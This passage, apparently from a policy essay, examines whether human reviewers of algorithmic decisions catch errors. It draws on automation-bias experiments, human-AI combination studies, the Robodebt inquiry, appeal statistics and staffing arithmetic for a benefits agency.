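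Under GDPR Article 22, the woman could argue that the model's recommendation was already the decision. The 20 seconds spent on her claim would support this argument, but figures for the whole office would be stronger evidence. If caseworkers approve nearly every refusal the model recommends, the case resembles SCHUFA. The agency would then have to point to a law that authorises automated decisions and protects applicants. If it couldn't, it would have had no right to decide her claim this way, even if the model had calculated her income correctly.

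In the UK, this one file might be enough to show that the refusal was solely automated. The caseworker had the power to withhold her approval, but she didn't consider the data behind the recommendation, and her review looks very much like the manager's glance at the red candidates. If the ICO agreed, that alone wouldn't make the refusal unlawful unless it relied on sensitive data without meeting the stricter conditions. The agency would, however, owe the applicant an explanation of the decision and, if she asked, a proper review by someone who could reverse it. She could wait a month for that while her rent is due.

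Article 86 would apply equally whether the caseworker had spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes on the case. Once the right applied, the agency would have to tell the woman that a model had recommended the refusal and that her income was the reason. If the explanation mentioned the back wages, she would know what to dispute.

The woman can't see the log, so she doesn't know that the review took 20 seconds. The GDPR helps her a little, because it requires the organisation to show that it processed her data lawfully. An agency that keeps no record of what its caseworkers open may find it hard to prove that any of them did more than sign the decision.

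## When human reviewers catch errors and when they miss them

An auditor can tell from a log that the caseworker never opened the woman's payslips, but not whether she would have caught the mistake if she had. She would have needed to find the relevant payment, work out what it was, notice that her answer differed from the model's, and trust her own answer enough to override the recommendation. In experiments, people have failed at each of these steps, but some reviewers have done well. A designer can learn more from comparing the failures with the successes than from an average.

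### The pull of the first answer

People who have seen one answer to a question tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether requiring people to judge a case before seeing an AI system's answer would prevent anchoring.

In the first experiment, 150 Spanish participants read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other half gave their own judgement first.

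In the third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the wrong rating were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. The people who judged first were then shown the rating and had to confirm or change their answer. Only 43% of them were right after this step, which was not reliably better than the 34% in the other group at the same step.

Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's answer, while another 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. The wrong rating seems to have made people unsure more often than it convinced them. A caseworker has no "medium" option, and if she is unsure, the easiest thing is probably to sign off.

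The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers judge nine cases with clearer evidence, and the AI was wrong in three of them. Participants who judged first again did better, but they lost that advantage once they saw the AI's wrong rating. In the end, 31% of one group and 30% of the other got all three of those cases right. An agency that makes caseworkers write down their own view first therefore gets a more independent opinion, but the final decision may be no better unless somebody else compares that opinion with the AI's rating.

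These participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that professionals are also affected. It describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers made up the suggestions, though, and a real product with so many errors would probably lose its users' trust.

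### Searching less, for something rare

Advice also affects how hard people look, and they can make errors of omission when the AI fails to flag a problem. In another mammography experiment, the typical reader found 71% of cancers, but only 39% of those the AI had failed to flag, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at those unflagged cancers less often and for less time.

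Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading a benefits file is a different task, but a caseworker who has checked 99 sound recommendations in a row has also learned that errors are rare.

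Reviewers may therefore get worse at catching errors as the system improves. Applicants can still be better off. Suppose a better model makes 10 errors in every 1,000 recommendations instead of 50, and the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 50%. The reviewers now miss 5 errors instead of 10. But an agency that assumes they still catch 80% will expect them to miss only 2.

### Nothing to check against

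A reviewer who has only the information the model had, as Sele and Chugunova's participants did, can do little except repeat the model's work, often less accurately. The caseworker can get more information by opening the payslips or phoning the applicant.

Whether reviewers can catch an error also depends on whether the right answer exists yet. They can check an estimate of last month's income against payslips. But if the system predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend in the next two years, a reviewer can only make another prediction, because the outcome isn't known yet.

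Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons use to predict reoffending. They report that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. Officials do not see the 18% figure when they use the system. The disagreement rate covers all prisoners, including the many whom the system may rightly class as low risk, so it doesn't show how often officials accept a mistaken "high risk" classification.

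### Advice that suits the reviewer or the employer

A reviewer may also see what a system is doing and go along with it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied this for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a lender or keep the money. They then trained models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models left out both details.

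Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if the person they chose had done well. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. The researchers told the generic-model group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair models as often as the generic ones. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair models, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic models, they discriminated against women, and their choices also shifted against Italians.

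Even when a model gave one applicant a much better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. People can therefore distrust a system and often overrule it, but still make more discriminatory decisions because of it.

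One reason may be that they didn't see preventing discrimination as their job. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. The experiment may have encouraged this, since it paid participants for performance and the generic models were more accurate in the researchers' tests (about 92%, compared with 85%). An employer that wants its reviewers to stop discrimination has to tell them so and accept any resulting loss in performance.

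The evidence is less clear on whether people use advice selectively to support their prejudices. Agudo and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants followed an algorithm more when it rated black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally whether they used a fair model, a generic model or no model. The AI didn't remove their prejudices, but it doesn't seem to have strengthened them.

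### Loss of skill

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators lose skills they no longer use. A study of colonoscopy suggests this can happen within months. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced a system that points out possible growths. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28% to 22%.

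The study was not randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same period. The doctors may also have become used to waiting for a prompt, a habit they could perhaps unlearn. Either explanation is a concern for an agency that plans to switch off the model in an emergency and have caseworkers assess claims by hand.

### What the knee scans show

The knee-scan experiment that Bauer cites is more favourable to human review than readers would conclude from its best-known figure. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for torn ligaments on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with AI and once without, in random order and 14 days apart. Their accuracy was 87.2% without AI and 96.4% with it.

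Wang and colleagues counted a mistake as automation bias if a clinician had diagnosed the scan correctly alone but got it wrong when shown the AI's wrong diagnosis. Clinicians made 290 mistakes in the 8,000 readings with AI, nearly three quarters fewer than the roughly 1,020 they had made without it. Automation bias accounted for 132 of the 290 mistakes, or 45.5%.

The published counts also allow an estimate of how well the clinicians reviewed the AI. The AI was wrong in about 9% of readings, and the clinicians still gave the right diagnosis in about 67% of these. When the AI was right, they gave a wrong diagnosis less than 1% of the time. Few agencies could claim to review AI this well. Even so, the clinicians working alone had correctly diagnosed 77% of the scans that the AI got wrong, so seeing its answer lowered their accuracy on those scans by about 10 percentage points.

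All the clinicians the researchers interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. The researchers had warned them not to rely on diagnoses that the system marked as low-confidence, yet those diagnoses misled them most often. Managers shouldn't rely on reviewers' own claims that they are immune to automation bias.

Real clinics are harder than this test, in which the clinicians looked for a single injury and knew researchers were recording their answers. Two of the study's authors worked for a medical AI company, and three had a patent on the model.

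### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. The paper reports differences as numbers of standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared.

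People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The first result is relevant to deciding whether to give caseworkers a model, and the second to deciding whether to use both when either could do the job alone. Sellers of AI tools can accurately quote the first result, and advocates of full automation the second.

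The second average combines very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. But adding a person to an AI that was already better lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. They illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. The table lists these alongside the knee scans.

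| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Knee scans, all clinicians | 87.2% | about 91% | 96.4% |
| Knee scans, clinicians without training in sports medicine | 79.0% | about 91% | 95.5% |

The last row doesn't fit the pattern. These clinicians were much less accurate than the AI, yet the combination did better than the AI alone. So a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still help, although on average lower accuracy is a bad sign.

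Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. They cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The results are similar. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

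AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so most of them probably used models older than those on sale in late 2026. If newer models are better at the tasks, reviewers will more often be worse at them than the AI, and future results may be closer to those for the hotel reviews than to those for the birds.

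### A trial in which radiologists did well

The best evidence from real work comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the standard procedure. In the AI group, a system scored each mammogram for risk, and then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could see the scores and the system's marks on suspicious areas.

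Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure. False alarms were about as common (1.5% with AI and 1.4% without), and the number of readings fell by 44%. The extra cancers could have been harmless ones, so the researchers also counted cancers found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which shows at least that the new procedure did no worse.

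This result is compatible with the experiments in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists. MASAI compared two procedures and did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. They may have missed some cancers because the AI didn't flag them, and found a larger number because it flagged others. The trial also didn't test the AI without radiologists, so it can't show how much they added. It does show that this combination served women better than two radiologists without AI, which was the choice the screening programme faced.

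### What the better reviews have in common

The reviewers who did well were competent on the cases the system got wrong. The clinicians in the knee study could diagnose most of the scans that the AI misread, whereas people trying to spot fake hotel reviews did barely better than chance. A reviewer's accuracy on the system's errors therefore matters more than their average accuracy. If the benefits model fails on irregular pay, the agency needs caseworkers who can assess irregular pay accurately, even if the model is more accurate than they are on everything else.

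Feedback may also help explain why some reviewers catch more errors than others. A radiologist who recalls a woman for further tests can find out whether she had cancer, while a caseworker who signs a wrong refusal finds out only if the applicant complains and somebody passes on the result. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that nobody told them whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well. The effect of feedback is still a reasonable guess, because none of these experiments varied it alone.

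Reviewers who take longer don't always make better decisions. *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants, found that how thoroughly people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions, and thorough checking usually takes longer. But the clinicians reading knee scans were both faster and more accurate with AI, taking 9.4 seconds per scan instead of 14.0. A minimum reading time would prevent the 20-second refusal, but a caseworker could still spend ten minutes on the wrong documents.

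The most promising difference is how the work was divided. MASAI used the AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader, rather than asking radiologists to approve a finished diagnosis. The 2026 analysis also found that combinations of people and AI did better, even compared with the better of the two alone, when they handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for experiments to test it. But it suggests that having a person redo or approve all the AI's work, which is what oversight rules usually bring to mind, may be one of the worst ways to use that person.

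### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some told officials to use their discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that all three approaches depend on people overseeing algorithms in ways that research suggests they mostly can't.

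Green thought the policies did harm as well as failing to help. They allow an agency to adopt a tool it admits is flawed, on the grounds that a person will catch the errors. If the person doesn't, the rule has made a bad tool acceptable and given the agency someone junior to blame. Green would instead require an agency to first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

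The usual reply is that removing the person also removes responsibility and a way to correct mistakes. If no caseworker handles the woman's claim, nobody has to take responsibility for refusing it, and perhaps nobody at the agency knows enough about her case to correct the decision. A person can also notice errors that no designer foresaw. Agudo and colleagues, who share many of Green's doubts, say that they don't want fully automated decisions either, and that judicial decisions have to be fair, ethical and correctable as well as accurate.

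This reply is right about what people can contribute, but it doesn't justify every reviewer. A caseworker who signs off on a decision in 20 seconds takes responsibility only in the sense that others can blame her. Agudo and colleagues point out that people tend to credit the algorithm when it succeeds and blame the human when it fails. An agency could improve both responsibility and correction by naming a manager who answers for the model and giving an appeals official the power to pay the claim. Those people would still need to know how to assess a claim, so the agency would have to keep some experienced caseworkers.

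The reply also doesn't address Green's proposal. If an agency can't show that its oversight works, his answer may be that it shouldn't use the algorithm. He doesn't suggest keeping the algorithm and removing the person.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, take a position between the two. They still call human oversight essential, but want organisations to stop relying on individual reviewers. They recommend setting guidelines on when to override the AI and monitoring the decisions people and AI make together.

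Green is right that the agency should carry the burden of proof. It chose the model, it has the files, and it benefits if everyone assumes that the caseworkers catch the errors. But his test could also keep out tools that would help, because caseworkers make mistakes without a model too. Suppose they get 60 decisions in 1,000 wrong by themselves and 40 with the model, but catch few of the model's errors. The oversight would fail Green's test, yet rejecting the model would mean 20 more wrong decisions in every 1,000. If the model alone got only 30 wrong, the caseworkers' reviews would be adding 10 errors. An agency needs all three figures to tell whether the model and the reviews each reduce errors, but most of the experiments in the 2026 analysis did not compare people using a model with the model alone.

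## Deciding which checks to have and how many people they need

Few agencies have the resources for people to carefully check everything a model does, so they have to decide where their reviewers' time will prevent the most harm. The public's demands are a good place to start, because each one requires a different kind of check. The table separates stopping a faulty system from finding its errors later, because these need different people and information.

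| What people ask for | What this requires | Check | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone checks each output | Stopping a wrong decision before it does harm | Approval before effect | Decisions go out when no reviewer is at work |
| A person has the final say | Settling the doubtful and most harmful cases | Review of adverse or uncertain cases | A refusal gets no more attention than an approval |
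| Someone can stop the system | Limiting the damage from a fault in progress | Live monitoring with a stop | Staff on duty can see a fault but can't halt the system |
| Someone monitors it after launch | Finding errors that nobody complains about | Sampling afterwards | Managers learn of errors only from complaints |
| People can talk to a human | Getting facts that the file lacks | A reachable person | Phone staff can't open or change the file |
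| Somebody answers for the harm | Reversing the decision and explaining what went wrong | Appeal | Successful appeals never lead to changes in the system |

Having a person approve each decision before it takes effect suits decisions that could do serious harm, are hard to undo and can wait a day or two. It works badly at high volume, because reviewers run out of time and start approving decisions without checking them properly.

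Reviewing only adverse or uncertain cases makes sense when there are too many decisions to check them all and one kind of error hurts people much more than the other. But a model's confidence alone is a poor guide to which cases are uncertain. If the woman's back wages put her far over the income limit, the model would probably have given her refusal one of its highest confidence scores. So the agency should also send reviewers every file with features it knows the model handles badly, such as irregular pay.

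Live monitoring is for systems that act too fast or too often for anyone to approve each action. Gaube and colleagues point out that the time between a warning sign and the failure limits what an overseer can do. If a broken data feed causes hundreds of refusals overnight and the letters go out at six, a supervisor who starts at nine can't stop them. Holding the letters until noon would help her more than a better dashboard would.

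Sampling suits large numbers of decisions that the agency can still correct weeks later, but it doesn't help people whose files aren't in the sample.

Almost every system that makes decisions about people needs a person they can contact and a way to appeal. But appeals come too late for some applicants and miss mistakes in the applicant's favour, because hardly anyone appeals against being paid too much.

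### An agency with eight reviewers

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to decide 2,000 applications a day and refuses 300 of them. Its 8 reviewers each have 5 hours a day to read files, so together they have 8 × 5 × 60 = 2,400 minutes a day.

If they check every application, they have 72 seconds for each. That is hardly enough to open the payslips and work out what an unusual payment was. If they check only the refusals, they have 8 minutes for each.

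Managers can also start from the time a proper review takes. To find how many reviewers they need, they multiply the number of cases per day by the minutes per case, then divide by the 300 minutes each reviewer has. If a proper review takes 8 minutes, checking all 2,000 applications would take 16,000 minutes a day, which would require 54 reviewers. The agency would have to hire 46 more people or stop claiming that it checks every application.

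This figure is a minimum because it assumes that no one is ever absent. If two of the eight reviewers are away, the time available for each refusal falls from 8 minutes to 6. A day with 400 refusals has the same effect. Managers should decide beforehand whether to delay the extra files or have reviewers work faster. Delaying them is usually better if the agency pays applicants provisionally in the meantime.

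Checking only refusals leaves 1,700 approvals a day that nobody reads. If 2% of these are wrong, the agency makes 34 wrong approvals a day, and its reviewers find none of them however careful they are. Some of the affected applicants get too little, like a mother whose award leaves out the supplement for her child. Others get too much, and the agency may demand the money back after they have spent it.

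A random sample can show how common these mistakes are. Suppose the reviewers read 50 of the previous day's approvals, at 8 minutes each. This takes 400 minutes and leaves 6 minutes 40 seconds for each refusal. On average, the 50 files will include only one of the 34 wrong approvals, so sampling corrects individual mistakes very slowly. But after 20 working days, the reviewers will have read 1,000 approvals. If they find 20 wrong ones, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. That range is equivalent to roughly 400 to 1,050 wrong approvals among the month's 34,000.

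The estimate works only if reviewers choose files at random. If they pick files that look odd, they will find more mistakes but won't know how many remain in the others. A random sample can also miss problems in a small group. If people with irregular pay receive 3% of approvals, a day's sample will include only one or two of them. The agency could read ten extra files from that group each day and count them separately.

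Managers can use the same sample to decide when to stop the model. If the usual error rate is 2%, a rule to suspend automatic approvals when five or more of the 50 are wrong would cause a false alarm less than once a year. If the error rate jumped to 10%, the rule would catch it on the first day more often than not. A rise to 6% would take about a week to catch, on average. These figures hold only if the reviewers recognise a wrong approval when they read one.

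Reviewers don't need to spend the same time on every refusal either. If 200 of the 300 are simple, for instance because the applicant lives outside the area, and take 4 minutes each, reviewers can spend 12 minutes on each of the other 100.

The agency also needs staff to answer the phone and hear appeals. If 100 applicants a day call for 12 minutes each, that takes 4 more people. If 30 of the 300 refused applicants appeal and each appeal takes an hour, that takes another 6. With the 8 reviewers, the agency now needs 18 people. Real managers would have to time their own staff, but those who budget only for reviewers will probably have nobody free to answer the phone.

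### What happened when Australia removed the check

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and tried to recover benefits that the government believed it had overpaid. Its software did little more than simple arithmetic, but the government faced the same choice about human checks as an agency using an AI model. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, examined what went wrong. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview of its findings.

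For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income people declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. Each year, compliance officers investigated the roughly 20,000 files with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, made the employer provide exact payment details.

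Under Robodebt, the difference was enough to create a debt unless the person could explain it. The department planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, mostly online and with as little work by its own staff as possible. After the full launch in September 2016, it sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers had reviewed in a year.

If someone didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that income evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in all, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The software would assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had truthfully declared no income. The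 department could then demand back benefits she had been entitled to and add a 10% penalty.

To disprove the debt, people needed evidence of their pay from up to five years before. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had since gone out of business. Staff left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some letters went to addresses that people had left years earlier.

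In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected most people not to respond. It treated their silence as if they had no explanation. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The government had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this scheme. It later refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, which argued for the inquiry, puts the number of people with illegitimate debts at about 433,000.

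Compensation was an additional cost. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists about A$112 million that people received in 2022 and a further A$475 million that the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

The Robodebt scheme didn't even save staff time as it was supposed to. So many people had questions that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers. These workers lacked the necessary expertise, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

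Adding a caseworker's signature to each debt would not have fixed this. A reviewer who checked only whether the software had divided the annual income correctly would have approved nearly every debt. The old procedure had protected people because an officer had to find out what they had earned. More reviewers couldn't have made averaging lawful, either. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it might be unlawful, and the Solicitor-General advised in 2019 that averaging alone could not prove a debt.

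The checks that remained after a decision also failed to stop the scheme. Some people appealed to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The department corrected those people's cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, also looked into the scheme and reported in April 2017 that its rules reflected the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that an official had intentionally misled him during that investigation, though there was not enough admissible evidence for a criminal case. An outside overseer who depends on the agency for information can miss even a basic fault in the system.

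### Getting people to use notice, contact and appeal

Most people who receive a refusal never object, so appeals are a weak main safeguard. An agency may still be inclined to rely on them because they cost nothing until somebody objects.

In the United States, Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to the government's Medicare insurance, require doctors to get approval before some treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and nobody challenged the other 3.6 million. Insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals they reconsidered, or about 380,000, which is 9% of all refusals.

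Probably fewer than 80% of those 3.6 million unchallenged refusals were mistakes. People with strong cases are likely to appeal more often, and KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked paperwork that the appeal then supplied. But if insurers would have reversed even one in ten of the unchallenged refusals on appeal, that would be another 360,000 reversals, nearly as many as they actually made. KFF's figures don't separate refusals that involved AI from those that didn't.

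The share of appeals that succeed may depend partly on whether someone independent reviews the unsuccessful ones. In 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) suggests a possible reason for the higher Medicare Advantage rate. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which may encourage the insurer to look more carefully first. The three markets differ in other ways too, so this is only a plausible explanation. Automatic referral still has the advantage that sick patients don't have to request the independent review themselves.

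British figures show how easily an agency can misread its appeals. People who claim Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, must ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider a decision before they can appeal to a tribunal. According to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026*, 34% of completed reconsiderations of initial decisions led to an appeal. DWP changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing in 19% of those appeals, and tribunals overturned 3% of all initial decisions.

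Yet claimants won 64% of PIP appeals, according to tribunal statistics reported in Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall*. The two figures may not cover exactly the same period, but they are compatible because few decisions reach a tribunal. Neither is an error rate, though DWP's managers could quote the 3% to show that its decisions are sound, and its critics could quote the 64% to show that they are terrible.

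People have understandable reasons for giving up. Among claimants who did not appeal after reconsideration left their PIP award unchanged, the most common reason was that an appeal would be too stressful (37%), according to Disability Rights UK. Another 20% did not expect the award to change, and 20% were too unwell. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* points out that those who do appeal must explain their case and supply their evidence a second time.

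They also have to wait. The median PIP reconsideration took 87 days in October 2025 and 79 days in January 2026, according to a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*. The answer linked the improvement to extra decision-making staff. Someone who is behind with the rent can't wait 79 days for the first stage of a complaint.

A better procedure would start with the refusal letter. It should name the payment that took the woman over the limit for housing benefit and ask whether that payment was part of her regular wages. She can answer that without knowing any benefits law. If the letter only invited her to "submit further evidence", she would have to guess what the agency had got wrong.

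The phone number should be next to the question. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that people be able to make contact online, by phone or in person, with more face-to-face help for those who need it. Whoever answers should be able to see the file, correct an obvious mistake and suspend the refusal.

If the call doesn't settle the matter, the applicant should be able to appeal just by saying she disagrees. The agency already has her evidence and can pass it to a different official, along with a note of what she said on the phone. The Royal Commission also recommended that the agency generally not collect a debt while someone is disputing it. For a new claim like the applicant's, provisional payment would give similar protection.

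Successful appeals should also help people who never appealed. If three applicants in a month win their appeals because the model counted back wages as regular income, the analyst at head office should search for other refusals involving similar payments, and the agency should reopen them without waiting for complaints. Australia's department had the information to do something like this each time it lost at the tribunal.

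Making appeals easier will lead to more of them. In the constructed example, the agency would need 18 people to hear appeals instead of 6 if the share of refused applicants who appeal rose from 10% to 30%. It could avoid much of this extra work by settling simple cases, such as those about one payment, in a 12-minute phone call instead of a one-hour appeal. These suggestions are based on people's reasons for not appealing, so they may not work in practice. An agency could test them by sending the new letter to a random half of refused applicants and comparing how many mistakes come to light in each half.

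### When to leave out the check on single cases

Sometimes having a person check each case isn't worthwhile. Suppose the benefits agency raises the payments of 100,000 households by the same percentage every April. Reading each file for 8 minutes would keep all eight reviewers busy for 333 working days, and they would mostly be repeating the same multiplication. The agency would do better to test the calculation on a few hundred varied files beforehand and correct any remaining mistakes in the next payment.

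Speed can also be a reason to leave out the check. If a bank's system flags a suspicious card payment, waiting for an employee to approve a block could let a thief empty the account. A mistaken block may annoy the customer, but she can undo it by confirming the payment on her phone.

Another good reason is evidence that reviewers introduce more mistakes than they correct, even after the agency has given them better information and more time.

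A mistake can harm the applicant even if the agency can easily reverse it. A caseworker can cancel a refusal in a minute, but by then the applicant may have borrowed money at very high interest to pay her rent. In the constructed example, it would therefore be reasonable to let the model approve applications by itself, with people checking a sample of the approvals, while a person still decides every refusal.

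Some American health insurers have "gold card" programmes, which may exempt a doctor from some approval requirements if the insurer has consistently approved, say, 90% of that doctor's requests. An agency could similarly let a model decide certain kinds of case alone once samples had shown few errors over several months. That record would stop being good evidence if the provider updated the model or the benefit rules changed, so the agency should then bring the reviewers back until it had a new record.

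Managers also need to be careful with the figures for the cases that people still review. KFF explains that insurers with many gold-card doctors may report lower approval rates, because the most reliable doctors no longer appear in the figures. Similarly, if the benefits agency exempts its easiest cases from review, its reviewers will override the model in a larger share of the cases they still see, even though the model is no worse.

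An agency that stops having a person check each case needs other safeguards. Before the change, it needs evidence that the system does at least as well as its caseworkers, including for people in unusual circumstances. Afterwards, it should check a random sample of decisions and name someone who must suspend the system if errors pass an agreed limit. It also needs enough trained staff to process urgent cases by hand during a suspension, and records that let it find everyone a fault has affected. Those people still need notice, someone to talk to and an appeal that a person decides, whether or not the law requires it.

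The Australian government had a chance to gather the first kind of evidence. The department ran a pilot and a manual version of Robodebt in 2015, but it launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating either, according to the overview in Tasmanian Times. If officials had compared a few hundred people's averaged incomes with their payslips, they would have learned how often averaging was wrong before demanding money from anyone.

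## Giving reviewers information, time and authority

An agency that decides to keep caseworkers checking refusals still has to make the job possible. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what happens as a result.
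- Epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise a risk and to know what would avert it.
- Self-control: she can decide what to do and then do it, which includes being awake and able to pay attention.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and no conflicting interest stops her from trying.

Sterz and colleagues base these four conditions on a philosophical argument, not an experiment, and leave open how much of each is enough. The conditions are useful because a person needs all of them, so improving one can't make up for the lack of another.

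Sterz and colleagues think the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible for an outcome. If they are right, an employer that denies its reviewers any of the three can't fairly blame them for the errors that follow.

### Power to depart from the system

A reviewer has no causal power if they can only watch, or if they have only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Pressure from an employer can have much the same effect.

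naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, manages patients' stays in nursing facilities after they leave hospital. Its software, nH Predict, compares each patient with earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how long the stay will last. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had pressed staff to use the software to cut costs, as Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* recounts. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a post in a newsletter critical of insurers, says that internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. Staff who missed it risked discipline.

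For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. The target may instead have applied to the average across a worker's patients. A worker with 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, would then have had four spare days in total, fewer than a single patient who needed an extra week would have used.

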